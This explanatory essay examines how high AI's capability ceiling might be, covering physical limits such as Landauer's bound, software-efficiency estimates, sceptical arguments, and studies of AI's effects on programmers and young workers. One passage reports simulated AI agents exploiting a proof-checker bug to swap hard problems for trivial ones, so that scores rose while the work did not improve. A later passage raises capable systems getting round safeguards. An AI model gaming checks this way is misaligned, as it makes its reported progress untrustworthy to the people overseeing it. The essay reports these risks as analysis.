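Measured by weight times distance per joule, the 747 is about 15 times as efficient as the Wright brothers' first aircraft, but still less efficient than the albatross. All eleven flyers fall within two orders of magnitude of one another, which AI Impacts takes as some evidence that flight has a natural range of efficiency that extra effort would not easily extend. It calls the evidence weak because the sample is small and neither evolution nor engineers optimized only for efficiency. Still, in flight, a biological design may be fairly near the ceiling.

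The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. But airlines flew aircraft less efficient than an albatross and bought the extra fuel, because passengers would pay for the speed. AI companies have likewise chosen to buy more power rather than wait for hardware as efficient as the brain. Their lower efficiency holds them back only to the extent that electricity and chips become too expensive.

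### What physics allows

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the most ambitious estimate of how much further AI can progress. It measures that progress in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12, possibly more |
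| Better chips | about 6 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, with all the energy the Sun gives off | about 9 more |

Together these come to 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole output of the Sun. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

The estimate for chips starts from *Landauer's limit*, the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information. It equals

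kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, which means erasing at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, and gets a maximum of

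3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

Present chips manage about 10¹³. The ratio is three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI estimates that chips of the present kind could become 200 times more energy-efficient, which would cover roughly 2 of those orders of magnitude. The rest would require technology that nobody has built. Reversible computing, in which a machine never erases information, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, which applies only to operations that cannot be undone.

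A common but very uncertain estimate is that the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, or 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is five times as many per joule as a present chip does, but about 600,000 times fewer than the limit. So brains may be far from the best possible efficiency, even if flying animals are close to it.

The figure for chip production comes from multiplying two possible increases. In 2025 AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that their share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could raise the energy people capture about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Solar collectors in space could add another factor of a billion.

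These two estimates are sound as physics, but technologies have seldom stopped improving because they reached a physical limit. American steam plants levelled off at about half the efficiency that was physically possible, and Concorde's successors were never built. Forethought deliberately leaves out human constraints and accepts that progress could slow long before it reached any of these limits.

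### The estimate for software

Software accounts for the largest share of the room for AI progress on Earth, and its estimate is the least certain. Forethought estimates it in two parts.

1. A person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ operations. GPT-6, which did not exist when Forethought made the estimate, would take 10²⁹ if the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matched the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of its operations were as useful as one in a brain, the brain would learn 10⁵ times as efficiently. So software has at least 5 orders of magnitude of room.
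2. Brains are not the limit either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution searched blindly for a design that also had to survive and reproduce. A related paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden puts the gain from fixing all this at another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

The total is 9 to 15, and Forethought takes the midpoint.

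The first part depends on a model that OpenAI had not yet trained. The largest published estimate for training any real model is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Training of the model used as a starting point | Room up to the brain | Total room | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ operations | 5 | 9–15 | 12 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 2.7 | 6.7–12.7 | 9.7 |

The smaller starting point removes more than two orders of magnitude. It may not be the right one, because self-improvement depends on how large a model has to be before it can take over AI research. If training such a model takes 10²⁹ operations, the original figure stands, but somebody first has to pay for that training.

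Other parts of the calculation are less certain. The figure of 10²⁴ operations comes from an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ a second, multiplied over about thirty years, but estimates of the brain's speed differ by several orders of magnitude. The calculation also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped a newborn's brain. If much of our efficiency comes from evolution, the brain is weaker evidence of how efficiently a machine could learn from scratch. The extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude rest largely on informed guesses about improvements that nobody has made.

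However, the estimates would have to be very wrong for there to be no room for improvement. Even the bottom of the lower range, 6.7 orders of magnitude, is a factor of five million.

### Converting compute into ability

AI's ability grows much more slowly than effective compute. In recent years, each improvement as large as the gap between successive GPT models has taken about a thousand times more effective compute, according to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*. At that rate, a five-million-fold increase would produce just over two such improvements, 12 orders of magnitude would produce four, and all 32 would produce fewer than eleven.

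Four steps may still add a lot of ability. GPT-3 could write a passable paragraph, and GPT-4 could pass many professional exams. But nothing guarantees that each step, or each thousandfold increase, will bring as large an improvement as the last.

The same estimate looks far more dramatic when converted into time horizons. By the rules of thumb quoted earlier, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index, and every five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. Twelve orders of magnitude are 40 doublings of efficiency, which would double the time horizon 36 times. Starting from Mythos Preview's 4 hours at 80 per cent success, AI could then complete tasks that take a person tens of millions of years. This result is not credible, and shows only that the same estimate of physical room can look like a handful of product launches or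 like omnipotence, depending on the measure.

Companies can also use more effective compute to run more copies of an AI system instead of building a better one. Genewein and colleagues estimate the recent growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for software efficiency. The product is about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. If that growth continued for ten years, companies could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every one they can run today, which is more than one for every person alive. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still cut the cost of a given piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost under $1,000 in ten years.

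### Five reasons for a low ceiling

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, written in 2023 by someone with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, gives five reasons for the low ceiling described earlier. Its argument implies that most of this room is unreachable, though new evidence has since emerged on some of the reasons.

He begins with computing power, citing Wikipedia's statement that most forecasters expected Moore's law to end by about 2025. He also quotes a former head of Intel, who said in 2015 that progress was slowing. A commenter replied that Intel had since fallen well behind in the graphics chips that AI uses, so its troubles were a poor guide to the whole industry. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. Much of that growth came from buying more chips rather than better ones, so the spending limits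 discussed earlier matter more in the short run than the physical limit on how small transistors can get.

On algorithms, he compares AI with sorting a list. Programmers made the biggest gain early, between bubble sort in 1956 and quicksort in 1959, and have made only small improvements since. This is a good example of a plateau, but progress slowed because quicksort was already close to a provable limit. To sort a million items in random order, bubble sort needs about 500 billion comparisons and quicksort about 25 million. No method that works by comparing items can average fewer than about 18.5 million, so there was little left to gain.

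Nobody has proved a similar limit for learning. Commenters argued that better methods must exist because people learn from far less data than language models do. The author conceded that the argument they were challenging was his weakest, but replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's learning in advance, and that if neural networks had huge potential left, researchers should already have found it in forty years of work. But software efficiency has kept improving since then, by about threefold a year according to the older estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite and sixfold according to a newer one.

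His argument about data is stronger. Unlimited computing power would not help a system that had nothing new to learn from. He writes that a brilliant person who grows up in a rainforest will learn to identify plants but won't suddenly discover quantum physics. AI companies already use much of what people have written, and filming everybody's daily life would add little.

One commenter answered that humanity did get from identifying plants to quantum physics, but only in small steps over many generations, with more people and new observations. He concluded, much as the author did, that AI could improve exponentially only if it collected information from the world at an exponentially growing rate, and he couldn't see how it would.

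The author had cited an estimate that high-quality text would run out within about a year, but Genewein and colleagues now expect this later in the decade. Since 2023, AI companies have also found a partial way round the limit by training on artificial tasks with checkable answers, which has begun to use at least as much computing power as training on text. The author's argument that simulations can't produce knowledge beyond the assumptions people build into them looks wrong for mathematics. The DeepMind report lists recent work by AI that includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that software can verify. If AI produced all this by recombining its training text, recombination is much more powerful than the author supposed. His argument about simulations still has force in subjects where no program can check the answer.

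The fourth reason is that experiments take time. AI may produce excellent hypotheses, but somebody has to grow the cells or build the device, and drug research has been getting harder for decades. A commenter suggested that some fields progress slowly instead because researchers have poor incentives and produce unreliable results. AI might make quick gains there by sorting out what people already know. The author is probably right that experiments will seriously slow progress in most sciences, but that doesn't set a ceiling. Even if each round of experiments takes a year, progress can continue for centuries.

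His last reason is that the world is hard to predict. This is mathematically true of chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, they grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings, so measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain is smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest, and most meteorologists think detailed forecasts will never reach much beyond two weeks. A vastly more intelligent forecaster would face the same limit.

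But unpredictability limits everyone equally, and an AI system that competes with people only needs to predict better than they do. Chess programs win without knowing what their opponents will play, and poker programs have beaten professionals without seeing their cards. Unpredictability therefore gives us no particular reason to think the limit on intelligence is near human ability.

The author argues that a single constraint is enough to stop exponential growth. This is true of endless growth, but we can't infer from it how high the ceiling is. Each of his five constraints is real, and any of them might have stopped AI near its 2023 level, but AI has since passed that level on every measure discussed earlier.

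### Limits that might come first

Physical limits matter only if nothing stops AI before it reaches them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* Toby Ord lists several places where improvement might end:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and would lose a game that was sufficiently unfair.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others would be slow.
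- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** So may the best possible neural network.
- **Training data.** Many skills depend on knowledge that nobody has put into words.
- **The starting system.** It may have flaws that it can't overcome by improving itself.

The lowest of these ceilings limits progress at any given time. Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might stop well below perfect rationality, though people who write about one sometimes assume it would end only there. Two explosions that began from different systems might also end at different levels. A ceiling specific to one type of design, like that of propeller aircraft, would last only until somebody found another type.

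Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson agree that software has a ceiling, because only a finite number of programs can run on a given set of chips. But they expect it to be far above the first AI systems that can replace human researchers. They reason that humans are presumably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. People differ widely in ability, and humanity keeps gaining as its population grows and people specialise more, with no sign of a limit. The first automated researchers will also probably need far more computation to train than a brain uses while growing up, which would leave room to reduce the amount.

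This is probably the best general reason to doubt that human ability is a natural ceiling. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped at the highest level of ability possible. But the argument is about what some machine could do, and it doesn't show that present methods will produce such a machine.

Genewein and colleagues similarly think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They are more specific about the obstacles, listing seven bottlenecks that might slow or stop progress toward *superintelligence*, which they define as doing better than large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

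| Bottleneck | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, practice and data that AI generates |
| Money, chips and energy fall short | Revenue from AI, and more efficient chips and software |
| Neural networks prove to be the wrong method | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Many more AI researchers |
| AI cannot form new concepts | Learning directly from the world, or working in large groups |
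| Nobody can measure abilities beyond the human level | Tests that AI helps to write and mark |
| Society slows AI down on purpose | Economic and military competition |

They consider it an open question how much each one matters. They worry least about research getting harder. Chip makers took four decades of hiring to achieve the eighteen-fold rise in research effort that Moore's law required, but an eighteen-fold rise in the number of AIs doing research would take only about 15 months of growth in effective compute at the current rate. This estimate covers the thinking that research requires, but not the experiments.

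Money could be a harder limit. If training a model costs $1 billion, one GPT-sized step would take a run a thousand times larger, which would cost $1 trillion with the same chips and software. Further steps through spending alone would be unaffordable. The higher estimates of the ceiling therefore assume that efficiency keeps improving or that AI makes the world economy much larger.

The conceptual bottleneck, which Genewein and his colleagues call the *abstraction barrier*, is the most interesting argument for a ceiling near human level. A language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. People formed those concepts over centuries by observing the world and testing their ideas against it. If present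 models can only rearrange concepts they get from us, their rapid gains on tests come from mastering what humans know, and could stop near the edge of that knowledge.

Nobody has run this experiment at full scale, and the comparison is a little unfair, since almost no individual human could have got from the science of 1650 to relativity either. AI's recent results in mathematics are some evidence against the barrier, but they don't refute it, because a new proof may need no new concepts. An AI system that invented a concept as useful as force or the gene would be clearer evidence.

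The measurement bottleneck especially affects AI that improves itself, because self-improvement depends on measuring which changes are improvements. The report describes a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents tried to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. Scores kept rising even though the mathematics was no longer improving. A faster self-improvement loop would expose such bugs sooner, and people might not notice them once AI's work is beyond what they can judge.

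Even if individual AI systems level off at about human ability, Genewein and colleagues think that millions of them, working quickly and sharing everything they learn, might together become superintelligent. Companies and universities achieve things that none of their members could alone. But greater numbers help more with some tasks than others. In 1999 Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed and voted on each move, though he found it unusually difficult. Large groups do best at work that people can divide into parts and check. This includes much of engineering and science, but perhaps not the rare insight that opens a new field.

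The remaining bottleneck is a deliberate limit. Serious accidents or public anger could lead governments to cap AI's abilities at whatever level they chose, as they banned supersonic flight over land. Genewein and his colleagues doubt that a cap would hold for long, because any country that held back would expect its rivals to go ahead. Supersonic airliners were easier to give up because they were expensive and gave no government much of an advantage over another.

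## What AI would change if it levelled off

Nobody knows how high AI's ceiling is, so this section considers what would follow from a plateau at three levels: the abilities that AI systems had in late 2026, parity with skilled professionals across most computer-based work, and a level well above that. Researchers can study the first directly, but conclusions about the other two depend on arguments about what would slow work down once AI could do the thinking at little cost.

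### A plateau at the level of late 2026

Large effects should show up first in software, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

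That took ten months. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly distinguishable from chance, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used AI, then kept rising for months.

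With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while an AI tool reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but the study could not measure the value of the added code. AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the second figure is statistically uncertain. The researchers regard the company as closer to an upper bound than to a typical case.

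Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who use all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

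| Output | With AI, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step towards something a customer can use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at each stage, for which extra code is a poor substitute. Their estimate of how poor can go into a standard economic formula. Suppose that code x and human effort h matter equally and both start at 1. Output is then

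(½ x⁻³ + ½ h⁻³)^(−1/3).

If h stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are illustrative, but any weights give a finite limit.

The study also covered four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be bad, or customers may need time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

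Outside software, AI is spreading quickly but people use it lightly. The share of American firms using AI was 17.3 per cent in November 2025 and 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied based on the U.S. Census Bureau's two-weekly business surveys. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the recent average is 40.7 per cent, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. He recalls that a widely shared chart in September 2025 seemed to show large firms beginning to give up AI. The Bureau has since broadened its question, so old and new figures aren't comparable, but on the new question alone, use by large firms has risen by about ten percentage points since February.

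*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, which would be a respectable gain for one technology but far short of an industrial revolution.

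### Young workers

The most worrying evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used the payroll records of millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022 in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and had risen by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 per cent a year earlier. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Older workers show no similar gap.

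Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners are harder to supervise and train from a distance, and the jobs people can do from home are mostly those AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries up to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. In analyses that included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* adds that the fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

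Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found remains when they account for remote work, and it has kept growing, which the 2020 shift to remote work doesn't obviously explain. But they say the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before people used AI widely, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Both teams could be partly right, since they measured different things and Lambert and Schindler's data stop earlier.

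So far, AI seems to be a set of useful tools that has not transformed the economy. But these studies necessarily lag behind the technology, and AI would continue to have effects even if its abilities stopped improving. Firms would keep adopting it and learning to use it, and it would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's systems can do to become a commodity that anyone can buy from several suppliers, even if the best systems stop improving. They call this *cognitive industrialisation*.

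Demirer and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about that, because making code even easier to produce does little for a firm that lacks people to decide what to build and check that it works. Anyone's estimate would be very uncertain, but my guess is that a plateau at this level might matter about as much as the internet did.

### A plateau at the level of skilled professionals

Parity would mean an AI system could do most computer-based jobs about as well as the people who are good at them. Those who think this would be enough to be transformative point out that software could outproduce people without being cleverer than them. Each good human engineer takes over twenty years to train, but once a company has trained an AI engineer, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. A system that worked around the clock at ten times human speed would do as much work in a week as 42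 people with 40-hour jobs.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* lists further advantages that have nothing to do with intelligence. AI workers wouldn't get tired or play office politics, and a team would never have to wait for its one expert, because it could copy that expert. The essay estimates that these advantages might make AI several times as productive as equally able people. But it also suggests that a million copies of Einstein working on one project would spend much of their time on routine tasks or waiting for experimental results.

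Waiting of this kind is a bottleneck like the one in Thorstad's argument, and its cost is easy to calculate. If AI takes over a share p of the time that a process needs and does that part s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If AI makes the steps that take up 80 per cent of a process's time instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process runs only five times as fast. If AI makes those steps ten times as fast instead, the process runs about 3.6 times as fast. The gain is much smaller when those steps take up less of the total time. If a new drug takes three years to design and seven years to test and approve, instant design cuts the total from ten years to seven.

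This formula gives the time that one project takes, but many projects can run at once. If AI designed ten times as many promising drugs and companies tested them all at the same time, ten times as many might reach patients each year after the same seven-year wait. The testing would take far more patients, doctors and money. The slow part can sometimes be sped up too. When human review held up work at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the company handed much of the reviewing to AI within months. Hospitals and courts would presumably be slower to do the same, since the law often requires a person to be responsible, and patients and defendants may want that too.

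AI's effect on a whole economy would depend in large part on how much work is done on computers. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37 per cent of American jobs, which pay 46 per cent of wages, could be done entirely from home. If those are roughly the jobs that AI could do at parity, AI would fall just short of the half of all wages that Karnofsky's test requires.

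The same figure gives a rough estimate of the direct gain. Suppose AI did all that work at no cost, everyone who had done it moved to the other 54 per cent, and the economy needed the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. Output would rise by a factor of 1/0.54, or 1.85. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 3 percentage points a year to growth, which would be extraordinary by modern standards. But a one-off gain of 85 per cent would be much smaller than the rise in average incomes in the first industrial countries, which have grown more than tenfold since 1800.

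The case for transformation at parity therefore rests mainly on what AI would invent. If millions of AI engineers designed robots that could do most physical work, the other 54 per cent would stop being a bottleneck. How soon that happened would depend on factories, materials and testing as well as design.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest account of why the effects would come slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, through institutions that people continue to run. Their claim is about pace and control, and it allows for large effects, since they count electricity as a normal technology. Genewein and colleagues misread the title when they take it to mean effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

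They divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt those products, and finally whole industries reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed, and rapid invention doesn't make industries reorganise faster. Factory owners, for example, had to change the layout of their buildings and reorganise the work before they got the full benefit of electric motors.

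They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. An organisation can discover such failures only by trying the tool in real conditions, and those trials can't run as fast as a computer does.

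Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would automatically give AI power over people. They focus on how much a system can change in the world, which people can limit with monitoring, restricted access and emergency stops. They expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI, much as industrial workers came to operate machines.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply by Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, argued that doctors, lawyers and officials had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. It also argued that AI companies could use AI to speed up their own research even if everyone else adopted it slowly. The second point is more damaging, because a laboratory that automates its research can do so before any hospital or court reorganises. The first proves less than it seems to, since people can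 use chatbots every day without their employers producing any more.

The electricity comparison is also imperfect because a motor could not help redesign the factory, while an AI system as capable as a good manager or engineer could. Such a system might join a firm much as a new employee does, by reading the documents and asking questions. Present systems aren't that good, so their slow adoption so far is only weak evidence of how firms would treat ones that were.

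The software company's record partly fits both accounts. Ten months is slow compared with the release of new models, but very fast compared with the decades that electrification took. The fall in human review fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account less well. It happened at a company in no particular danger, simply because people could not keep up, which suggests that supervision may weaken where AI is most productive.

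### A plateau well above human ability

Genewein and colleagues stress that AI systems that levelled off far above the best professionals would still not be omnipotent. Such systems might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate. But a technology can remain extremely dangerous after it levels off, as nuclear weapons have. The Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear bomb in history in October 1961, sixteen years after Hiroshima, and it was more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped there. No country has tested a larger one in the 65 years since.

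The rise towards such a limit could also be sudden. Second Thoughts gives one reason why modest improvements in skill might have large effects. If a better planner finds a route with half as many steps and completes each in half the time, the project takes a quarter as long, and large projects have many layers of planning where such gains can multiply. The essay leaves open whether AI somewhat above human level would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing new models. It forecasts a messy period of years or decades, because experiments and hardware would still slow the work.

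Even a few years might be too little time for governments to respond. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force 40 months later, after legislators had revised it to deal with systems like ChatGPT. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. A rise that ended after three years could be over before a law meant to govern it took effect. Even the tenfold speed-up in research that worries Ord would cause this problem.

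Bottlenecks may also delay AI's benefits more than its harms, because a useful product needs every part to work, while an attacker may need only one weakness. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. Defenders can use the same ability, but they have to install the repairs on every machine. Attackers face bottlenecks too. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

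The gravest danger is that very capable systems, whose work people could no longer check, might pursue aims their owners did not intend. This could happen even if the systems' intelligence were limited, provided they could get round the safeguards in place at the time.

### Two different doubts

Sceptics about transformative AI raise two separate objections. Some doubt that AI will reach the transformative threshold. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI has a low ceiling, and Marcus emphasises its unreliability. Others doubt that AI at that level would have the predicted effects, at least within a few decades. Narayanan and Kapoor are the leading example, though they also have reservations about whether AI will reach the threshold.

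*Making AI Inevitable* argues that the whole debate depends less on technical facts than on people's beliefs about history and how technology changes. That is true of some of the debate, such as how far to trust the comparison with electricity. But the two doubts also lead to different predictions. If the first is right, AI should stop improving at long, untidy tasks that no computer can mark. If the second is right, AI could keep improving at those tasks while releases of finished software, drug approvals and economic growth changed much more slowly.

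In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and several members of the AI Futures Project agreed that a strong form of human-level AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon anyone will develop such a system and how long deploying it would take.
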